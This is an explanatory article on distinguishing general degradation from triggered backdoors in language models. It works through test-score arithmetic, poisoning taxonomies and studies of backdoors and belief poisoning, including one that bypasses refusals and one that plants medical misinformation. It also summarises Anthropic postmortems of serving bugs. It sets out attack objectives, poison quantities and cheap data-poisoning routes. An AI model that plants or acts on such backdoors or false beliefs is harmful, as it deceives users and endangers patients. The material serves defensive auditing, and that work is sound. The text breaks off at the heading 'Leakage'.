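# Telling general performance degradation from a triggered backdoor in a suspect AI model

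## The two faults and how they differ

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour planted to appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A model with general performance degradation does worse on ordinary inputs, without a trigger, either in every subject or in just one. A suspect model may have either fault or both. The two faults have different causes and leave different evidence, and a repair for one may not fix the other.

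Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on its own documents and then tests it on 1,000 questions. The fine-tuned model, here the suspect model, answers 800 correctly. The reference model, a trusted copy from before the fine-tuning, answers 900 correctly. The company expected the two scores to match, so it suspects that somebody has tampered with the model. The ten-point drop is a good reason to worry about the model's quality but a poor reason to suspect a backdoor, as the arithmetic below shows.

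### Terms

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by adjusting them step by step so that the model makes fewer errors on example data. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or field. Many developers fine-tune by leaving the original weights unchanged and training an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

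Poisoning is tampering with training data or weights to change what a model does. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, describes how attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data, slipping malicious code into the training software or altering the weights directly. The tampering may also happen before fine-tuning. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes poisoned weights that an attacker can publish for others to download. After the victim fine-tunes them, the model performs its task as well as a clean one but still reacts to a trigger word such as "cf". The company in the example therefore cannot limit its suspicion to the fine-tuning data, and a downloaded base model is a good reference only if there is independent reason to trust it.

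The payload is what the backdoor does when the trigger switches it on. In a simple example from *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the experimenters picked 5%, 10% or 20% of an image classifier's training images at random from outside class 0, stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each, and relabelled them as class 0. The square is the trigger and the answer "class 0" is the payload. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and the payload can be anything the model can write, including insecure code or compliance with requests it would otherwise refuse.

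Testing such a model takes two sets of inputs. In the white-square experiment, the experimenters left one test set unmodified and made a second by stamping the square onto test images from outside class 0. The first set gives the clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. The second gives the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload.

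The attack success rate differs from the error rate on triggered inputs. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) defines the attack success rate over inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's target class, because a correct classification of an image from that class is not evidence that the backdoor worked. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and a backdoor that makes it label every triggered image as class 0. Its attack success rate is 100%, but its error rate on a full test set stamped with the trigger is 90%, because the images that really are class 0 are still classified correctly. The gap can be much wider with language models. A payload that adds a malicious link below a correct answer could succeed every time without lowering the model's score on a test that grades only the answer.

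### What a test score can contain

Every input in a test either contains the trigger or does not. Let p be the share that do, A0 the model's accuracy on the inputs without the trigger (its clean accuracy) and A1 its accuracy on the inputs with it. The measured score A is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by how common each sort of input is:

A = (1 − p) × A0 + p × A1

When p = 0, the second term is zero and A = A0, whatever the value of A1. If none of the 1,000 questions contains a trigger, the suspect model's 80% is its clean accuracy. A backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary inputs would have left that figure at 90%, so it cannot explain the ten-point drop. Either something else has lowered the model's performance on ordinary questions, or the software that runs the model is at fault.

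The table gives the scores of four imaginary models on a test with no triggers and on a test with triggers in 1% of the questions.

| Model | A0 | A1 | Score at p = 0 | Score at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always-on degradation | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Backdoor | 90% | 0% | 90% | 89.1% |
| Both faults | 80% | 0% | 80% | 79.2% |

At p = 0, the model with a backdoor scores the same as the sound one, and the model with both faults scores the same as the one that is only degraded. The company can tell from its 80% score that its model is in the second or fourth row, but not which. If the model had scored 90%, the company would have been equally unable to choose between the first and third rows.

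The owner does not know p and might wonder whether the trigger was in the test by accident. Rearranging the formula gives the share of questions that would have to contain the trigger to explain the drop, p = (A0 − A) / (A0 − A1). If the backdoor ruins every answer it touches, so that A1 is zero, a drop from 90% to 80% requires the trigger in 11.1% of the questions, or about 111 of the 1,000. If the model still gets half of the triggered questions right, the figure rises to 25%. An attacker has good reason to avoid a trigger that common. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from NIST, the US standards institute (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a trojan, another name for a backdoor, as having a trigger that is rare in normal use, because a common one would harm the model's ordinary performance and make its users suspicious.

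There is one way for p to be large without the trigger being common in the world. If the trigger happens to be in text the test adds to every question, such as a standing instruction at the top of the prompt, then p = 1 and the measured score is A1. That would be an odd coincidence, but it is easy to rule out by running the same questions with different added text.

Published attacks show the pattern in the third row. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a backdoored model that detects faults in computer-controlled equipment. The model's F1 score, which combines how many faults it catches with how many of its alarms are correct, was high on clean data and low on triggered data. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes a successful attack as one that maximises the attack success rate and preserves performance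 on clean data, so an attack that lowers clean accuracy by ten points fails at the second goal. Some attacks do fail this way. Some backdoors also leak, which means that payload-like behaviour appears on inputs without the trigger and lowers A0. A drop in A0 is therefore some evidence of a backdoor, but weak evidence.

### Three kinds of poisoning

The most widely available names for these outcomes in the security literature are NIST's. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

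Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs until it is of little use. A simple method is label flipping, in which the attacker adds training examples with wrong labels, though it may take a large proportion of bad examples to work. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output only on a small number of inputs that the attacker has chosen in advance. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave on any input that contains the trigger. A backdoor is more flexible than a targeted attack because the attacker can add the trigger to inputs that did not exist during training, but the attacker has to act twice, first to poison the training and then to get the trigger into the deployed model's input.

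Sources classify these attacks differently. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoor poisoning as a special case of targeted poisoning because both affect only specific inputs. This makes little difference to an owner who has only a test score, since neither attack has to change the average much. Some attacks fall between these categories. NIST's report describes poisoning aimed at a whole subpopulation of inputs, and a supply-chain attack that manipulates the randomness in training to lower accuracy on chosen classes. Either attack makes the model consistently worse on one subject, without a trigger, and lowers its overall score in proportion to that subject's share of the test.

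According to the same report, availability attacks are usually detectable by monitoring standard performance metrics, because they cause a large degradation. The company's 80% in the running example is the sort of result that availability poisoning would produce, so tampering is still a possible explanation. But the drop alone doesn't show that there was an attack, because many other things can make a model worse. Normal metrics wouldn't rule out a backdoor either.

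### Whether it is conditional, and whether anyone planted it

All of NIST's classes involve an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design and implementation flaws that cause ordinary inaccuracy, which is reasonable in a taxonomy of attacks. The owner of a suspect model cannot assume an attacker, and has to ask separately whether the fault depends on a condition and whether someone planted it. All four combinations of answers occur, but people often merge the questions. They wrongly infer that a fault limited to certain inputs was planted, or that one affecting all inputs was accidental.

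A condition is best defined narrowly, as a feature of the input or the circumstances that should not affect the right answer. For example, a white square in the corner of a photograph does not change what the photograph shows. A model that is bad at chemistry also fails conditionally in a loose sense, since it fails on chemistry questions, but this does not meet the definition because the subject of a question does affect its answer.

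Deliberately planted unconditional faults are the oldest kind in the poisoning literature. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues, whose work NIST's report summarises, designed an attack on spam filters that learn from the mail they receive. The attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from legitimate messages. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block legitimate mail, even messages that have only ordinary wording and no special feature.

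Unconditional faults can also arise without anyone intending them. When a developer trains a model on new material, the model can get worse at tasks or forget facts that it had learned before. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, among the risks of continued fine-tuning. The effect closely fits the company's situation, since a model fine-tuned on one firm's documents could well lose ten points on a test of general knowledge.

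The white-square classifier is the standard example of a fault that is both conditional and planted. The experimenters chose the condition and the response, and the square is unrelated to the content of the image.

People tend to forget the fourth combination, a fault that is conditional but apparently accidental. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the cybersecurity company's tests of DeepSeek-R1, a large language model released by the Chinese firm DeepSeek in January 2025. The testers combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 variants of a one-line instruction about whom the code was for, and ran every combination five times. When the instruction gave no such details, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. When it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a location irrelevant to every task,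 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities.

The result for each variant rests on only 250 answers. Another language model graded them, and in a check against a human's marks it had been right about vulnerable code 91% of the time. CrowdStrike calls the differences statistically significant but describes no correction for having tried 121 variants, so the exact size of any one effect is somewhat uncertain. The overall pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the variants that made the code worse cluster around Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests the worse code is instead a side effect of training the model to respect Chinese political requirements.

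This is not a backdoor as defined here, because nobody seems to have planted it. A search for triggers could still find it, but an ordinary benchmark would almost certainly miss it. If one prompt in a hundred mentioned Tibet, the overall share of vulnerable code would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point, according to the formula.

The two questions also call for different kinds of evidence. An owner can investigate whether a fault is conditional by changing the model's inputs and watching its outputs. The answer determines which users are exposed and what a repair has to fix. Whether someone planted the fault determines whom the owner can still trust, and whether every other model from the same supplier is suspect too, but the model's behaviour is a much poorer guide to this. *Generative AI Models* (2024) points out that so many people and companies handle a publicly shared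 model that it can be difficult to attribute a vulnerability to any one of them. Vassilev and colleagues also report a result by Khaddaj and colleagues, who showed that without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. A case for sabotage therefore usually needs evidence from outside the model, such as the training data, the history of the weight files or a record of who had access to them.

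## Why a model can be worse on every input

The company whose fine-tuned model fell from 90% to 80% on ordinary questions needs an explanation that doesn't involve a trigger. Many possible causes are accidents, and some don't change the model's weights. Those can lie in the text added around each prompt, the settings for choosing words, or the software and chips that do the arithmetic.

### Changes to the weights, the prompt and the settings

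The most obvious possible cause in the company's case is catastrophic forgetting during fine-tuning. It happens because the same weights contribute to answers about tax law, chemistry and French grammar, and each training step adjusts them only for the current examples. If those examples are all company documents, nothing in the training penalises a step that makes the chemistry answers worse, and over thousands of steps the damage can add up. Users then see a model that answers questions about the company's business well but gets general questions wrong that the base model got right. Developers can limit the damage by mixing general examples in with the new ones. Training an adapter doesn't prevent the effect, since the adapter acts on every input, but it leaves the original weights unchanged.

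Quantisation damages a model by rounding its weights. Each weight is stored in fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory and usually runs faster. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. Suppose the weights in one block lie between −0.8 and 0.7, and the 16 available values are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. If the block also contains one unusually large weight of 7, the 16 values must cover the range from −8 to 7. They are then 1 apart, and every weight between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero. Practical methods avoid this by using small blocks and treating outliers separately. Some rounding error remains on every input, but it matters most where the model gave two words nearly equal probability, or where one wrong step spoils a long calculation. A user might notice no change in conversation but find more mistakes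 in arithmetic or code.

A wrong prompt template can make a model look much worse than either. A chat model's training examples mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and different model families use different markers. If the software wraps a prompt in another family's markers, the model receives a format that was rare or absent in its training data. It may then ignore instructions, write the user's next message or fail to stop.

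Decoding settings control how the system picks each word from the model's probabilities. One of them, the temperature T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the right word has a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10% at T = 1, these become 75% and 25% at T = 2, and an answer that depends on several such choices will usually go wrong. A low limit on answer length causes a different failure, in which the model reasons correctly but is cut off before it reaches the result.

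Mistakes of this sort happen in large commercial products too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes, including one to a setting and one to a prompt. The setting was the default reasoning effort, or how long the model works on a problem before answering, which Anthropic lowered from high to medium on 4 March. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users said the tool felt less intelligent, though most of them kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April.

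On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the tool's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to at most 25 words and final answers to at most 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss in performance. Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Comparing the models' weights before and after would not have revealed the cause, because only the prompt had changed.

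### Faults in the serving software

Serving software receives each request, sends it to a machine, runs the model and picks the output words. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this software that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially about 0.8%, to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across servers unintentionally raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex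 AI.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many users, because someone who sends 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a 30% chance of having it happen at least once. The chances were not really independent, because after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-up messages tended to go there too. As a result, some users had a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

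A benchmark might show little of this degradation. The effect can be estimated with the formula for a mixed test score, using misrouted requests in place of triggered ones. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and fails every misrouted one, misrouting 0.8% of them lowers its score by 0.7 points, and misrouting 16% lowers it to 75.6%. The true effect must have been smaller, since the misrouted answers were worse but not all wrong. A benchmark that bypasses the production routing would show no loss.

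The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that didn't belong in the text. Someone who asked a question in English might get Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests it affected.

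Anthropic introduced the third fault at almost the same time (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August), and it was the hardest to diagnose. To save time, the TPU servers used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Any errors were supposed to affect only the least probable tokens, which hardly matter. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be dropped.

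An earlier workaround had been hiding this bug. Anthropic's engineers added it in December 2024, after noticing that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero. They later traced the disappearing tokens to numerical precision. The models compute probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler was converting some steps to 32 bits for speed. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, for instance, differ in 32 bits but round to the same value in the 16-bit format, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. The August rewrite fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug.

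The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but again doesn't say what share of requests were affected. It removed the change from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. It couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but removed the change there too as a precaution. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

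Anthropic had been checking its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, engineers' spot checks and trial deployments to small groups. Anthropic says the evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A stray token in a long answer may not change the final result, which is often all that a benchmark grades. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

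Anthropic learned of the problem from users, whose first complaints, in early August, were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for the company to open an investigation. Even then it didn't immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's change to its load balancing. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and has committed to running quality checks continuously on its production systems.

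All three faults were conditional on things that should not affect the right answer to a question: the choice of server, the type of chip or the size of the batch. Nobody had planted the faults. The conditions were not in the prompt, so an investigator who varied the wording of questions would have found no trigger. From the outside, the models seemed to get worse at random.

The remaining change in the 2026 account resembled a backdoor even more closely, because it affected only sessions that a user had left for more than an hour. A benchmark that ran without such a pause would not have triggered it. On 26 March Anthropic shipped an update meant to delete a model's old reasoning once, when the user returned to the session. A bug made the software delete it again at every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users described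 it as forgetful and repetitive. The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic then took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

Anthropic wrote both accounts, and outsiders cannot easily check its statements that it never degrades its models on purpose. However, the technical detail is specific, and much of it is unflattering to the company.

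### Poisoning that lowers overall performance

Someone who wants to degrade a model on purpose can poison its training data. (A model that underperforms deliberately when tested is a separate problem.) The crudest method is label flipping, and a short calculation suggests why it can take so many bad examples. Suppose that honest labellers would mark a certain sort of email as spam 90% of the time, and that the attacker flips a random share f of all the labels. The share of those emails still marked as spam is then

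0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × f

With 20% of labels flipped the result is 74%, and with 40% it is 58%. It stays above 50% until half the labels are flipped, so below that point a learner with unlimited data would still give the right answer. Real learners have limited data and memorise some of the wrong labels, so they degrade at lower flip rates. The attacker can also do more damage with the same number of flips by concentrating them on one class of input.

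A more economical attacker chooses the poisoned examples by optimisation. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisoned examples, V a set of ordinary inputs and L the model's error. The attacker looks for the P that maximises

L(V; θ*), where θ* is the set of weights θ that minimises L(D ∪ P; θ)

This is called a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. The inner one is the victim's training, which fits the model as well as possible to the data it receives. The outer one is the attacker's search for data that makes the resulting model as bad as possible. NIST's report describes such attacks on linear regression, support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks. The attacker may need access to the victim's model and training data to work out how each candidate P would change θ*. An attacker without that access can design the examples against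 a substitute model and hope they also work on the real one.

Some attackers cannot control how the training data is labelled. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus software labels it. Researchers have devised clean-label attacks for these situations, in which the attacker alters only the examples. In one version, a generative model adds noise to the training samples to maximise the trained model's error.

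A defender can measure broad damage of this kind. Nelson and colleagues, who designed the spam-filter attack of 2008, also proposed a defence that adds each example to the training data, checks whether accuracy falls, and discards the example if it does. This works only if the damage shows up in the overall score, so an attacker can evade it by aiming at something narrower. NIST's report gives the example of software that monitors industrial equipment for signs of attack and retrains on data from normal operation. During retraining, the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors so that the software learns to treat them as normal and raises no alarm when the real attack comes.

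### False beliefs without a trigger

In the narrow version of this attack, the attacker trains a language model to make false statements about one subject. There is no trigger, because everyone who asks about the subject is exposed to the false statements.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could do this through pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Most of their attacks were backdoors, but one had no trigger and was meant to change the model's beliefs. For that attack, they wrote 50 pairs of competing products and chose which product to favour at random. They also wrote 50 factual pairs and favoured the wrong answer in each,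 such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest.

Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 50 questions for each pair, each with one answer that supported the planted belief and one that contradicted it. They put 40 of the questions into the training data with the supporting answers, formatted as chats, and kept 10 for testing. The poison made up 0.1% of the training data. They then gave the models ordinary post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two prepared answers.

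After post-training, the poisoned models consistently preferred the planted answers about both products and facts. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model said no and gave made-up figures for the areas of both states. The test questions asked about the same pairs as the training questions, so the experiment shows that a planted belief survives rewording but doesn't show that it spreads to other subjects. The scoring also treats a slight preference for the false answer the same as a strong one.

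Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on general benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their models were trained for only about 5% of a full run and had little accuracy to lose. The clean 7-billion-parameter model scored 55% on WinoGrande, where random guessing scores 50%. Still, 100 false preferences would be unlikely to affect scores on tests of general reasoning.

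The attack looks feasible. Zhang and colleagues estimate that someone who edited Wikipedia at the right moments could control up to 0.27% of the data they drew on, well above the 0.1% their attack used. They also expect most filters to miss the false chats, which are in ordinary English. One of their attacks worked with only 0.001% of the data, but it was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. They did not try the belief attack with so little data.

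Alber and colleagues at New York University tested the effect of very small amounts of medical misinformation in training data, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They used the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one field with them, and trained models on the result. The models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and also more harmful content on other medical subjects.

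The team then replaced a smaller share of the training data. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the paper's result for vaccines, where replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. TechSpot adds that at 0.001%, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information.

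These figures are hard to interpret without the error rate of an unpoisoned model. If a clean model gave harmful answers to 70 questions in 1,000, a relative rise of 4.8% would mean about three more, while a rise of 4.8 percentage points would mean 48 more. The attack is a nuisance if the rise is relative and a serious danger to patients if it is in percentage points, but its low cost is alarming in either case.

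The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team ran. Neither changes to the prompt nor further instruction training undid the harm. The team had some success with a program that checks medical statements in a model's output against a database of verified relationships. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but this figure does not measure how often it flagged sound advice.

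A benchmark may not reveal such a fault, even though the fault affects every input about the poisoned subject, because so few of the questions concern that subject. Suppose 10 of the company's 1,000 questions are about vaccines, and the model's correct answers to these fall from nine to two. Its total score falls by only 0.7 percentage points, less than the sampling error of about one point in a 90% score on 1,000 questions.

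Editing a model's weights directly can produce the same pattern as poisoning its data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes such an attack. Changing 1.1% of the weights planted false biomedical facts while maintaining the model's performance on other biomedical tasks. The paper reports tests of the method on 1,025 such facts.

The same thing can happen in fine-tuning, which is closer to the company's situation. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 1,200 hospital discharge notes, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They told a model to argue against the Covid-19 vaccine for each patient, prescribe ibuprofen with warfarin (a combination that raises the risk of bleeding) or order unneeded scans. They then fine-tuned other models on these answers,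 paired with ordinary questions with no trigger phrase.

The table compares versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean answers with versions fine-tuned only on poisoned ones. The clean result comes first in each cell. The last three columns show accuracy on general medical benchmarks.

| Target of the attack | How often the model gave the recommendation | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
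| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% → 20.4% | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Harmful drug pair | 0.5% → 60.2% | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Unneeded scans (MRI shown) | 45.5% → 97.0% | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

Yang and colleagues call the differences on the benchmarks negligible, which slightly understates them, since the vaccine model's loss of 3.7 points on MedMCQA is more than three times its standard error. But the clean models also differ among themselves, by up to six points on PubMedQA, and the model trained to order needless scans did slightly better than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. An owner who saw only the benchmark scores could not have picked out the poisoned models. The benchmarks covered the right field, but they measure medical knowledge, and a model can keep that knowledge and still give bad advice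 when someone asks whether a particular patient should have a vaccine.

Testing the model on that exact question would have exposed the attack, but only by comparison with a reference model. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient in the test set, while Llama-2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, recommended it for 8%, a lower rate than the poisoned GPT-4o's.

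## How a backdoor works and what it does when the trigger is absent

If a model gives everyone bad vaccine advice, its owner can find out by asking it about vaccines. But if the bad advice depends on a backdoor, the model answers the same question well unless the input contains the trigger. The attacker has to train the model both to answer ordinary inputs normally and to produce the payload when the trigger is present. This training often leaves imperfections in the ordinary answers, and an owner who doesn't know the trigger usually has no other evidence of the backdoor.

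### The training objective

The error that training reduces is called the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the ones in the training data. Write x for an ordinary input, y for its right answer, T(x) for the same input with the trigger added, and y* for the payload. If f_θ is the model with weights θ and ℓ is the loss on one answer, the attacker wants the weights that minimise

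L(θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + λ × average of ℓ(f_θ(T(x)), y*)

The term before the plus sign keeps ordinary answers normal. The term after it, weighted by λ, trains the model to produce the payload when the trigger is present. *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same two goals for a language model. Its normal-behaviour term covers harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so the model must keep refusing harmful requests when the trigger is absent.

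An attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's training data has no control over the loss. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, describe how the victim's ordinary training does the work instead. The victim minimises the average loss over all the data, clean and poisoned together. If a share α of the examples is poisoned, that average is

(1 − α) × clean loss + α × poisoned loss

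which amounts to choosing λ = α / (1 − α). With 1% poison, the payload gets about a hundredth of the weight of normal behaviour.

Such a small weight can be enough because the two terms apply to different inputs and needn't conflict. Suppose that 100 training examples contain similar requests, and that 99 have normal answers while one contains the trigger and has the payload as its answer. A model that ignores the trigger does best by giving the payload a probability of 1% every time, for an average loss of 0.08 bits. (If α is the fraction of examples with the trigger, the loss is −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α).) A model that uses the trigger can reduce the loss to zero, so training favours using it.

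The gain from using the trigger rises to one bit when 50 of the 100 training examples are poisoned, but falls to zero when all 100 are, because a model that always gives the payload then gets every example right. The attacker therefore needs normal examples as well as poisoned ones, so that the model learns to give the payload only when the trigger is present.

The normal-behaviour term penalises changes only on inputs like those in the clean data, so the model's behaviour on other inputs can change without raising the loss.

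### How many poisoned documents it takes

In their pre-training experiments, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, usually 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poison for a larger model.

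The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and repeated every run three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

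To measure the result, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 pieces of text it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger at the end. They then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens are far less probable than ordinary prose, so gibberish has a very high perplexity. Souly and colleagues counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, since at that point the text was noticeably worse.

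With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in every model.

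This measure compares a model's output with and without the trigger, so it doesn't detect degradation that is always present. A model that always wrote gibberish would show no rise when the trigger was added, and neither would a sound model. A rise shows that the fault depends on the trigger, but showing that ordinary output is unharmed requires a comparison with an unpoisoned model.

Souly and colleagues made that comparison by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The training data contained harmless instructions, along with equal numbers of harmful requests that had the trigger and were answered and harmful requests that lacked it and were refused. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack success rate, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The models still refused harmful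 requests when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase. Their scores on standard benchmarks were close to those of a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues used a switch from English to German as the payload. They continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Here too, the number of poisoned examples the model had seen mattered much more than their share. They defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in English, so a perfect score doesn't show that the English was good.

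The payloads were all fairly simple, and a more complicated one may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives a commercial model's post-training. Even so, the company in the running example can't rule out a backdoor by arguing that its supplier's training data was too large for a few bad documents to matter.

### Degradation as the payload

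In the gibberish backdoor, the payload is itself a loss of quality. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because the model becomes useless whenever the trigger is present. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice could choose a payload that makes the answers worse but not obviously broken.

He and colleagues built such a backdoor in 2024. The trigger was a condition that users place on the answer and can word in many ways, such as a limit on its length. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. Performance on mathematical reasoning fell sharply when the request met the condition and stayed close to a clean model's when it did not. Writing quality fell less under the condition, and also fell slightly without it.

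He and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo's normal abilities with the MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows the model's accuracy at three levels of poisoning, with results for a similar attack whose payload was harmful answers.

| Payload | Before poisoning | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning or writing | 72.6% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 67.2% |
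| Harmful answers | 72.6% | 72.3% | 71.5% | 69.1% |

He and colleagues call the decrease slight, but the largest loss, 5.4 points, is more than half of the company's ten-point drop. The loss also grew with the share of poison, so ordinary side effects of fine-tuning are unlikely to explain all of it. At 10% poison, the model therefore had both a backdoor that made it much worse under the condition and some degradation without it. At 1%, the degradation without the condition would be hard to notice.

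A model without a backdoor may also do worse when it has to be brief. Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude's answers short lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%, and nobody had tampered with those models. If a suspect model makes more mistakes in short answers, the owner should test a reference model under the same length limit before concluding that the limit is a trigger.

### Leakage

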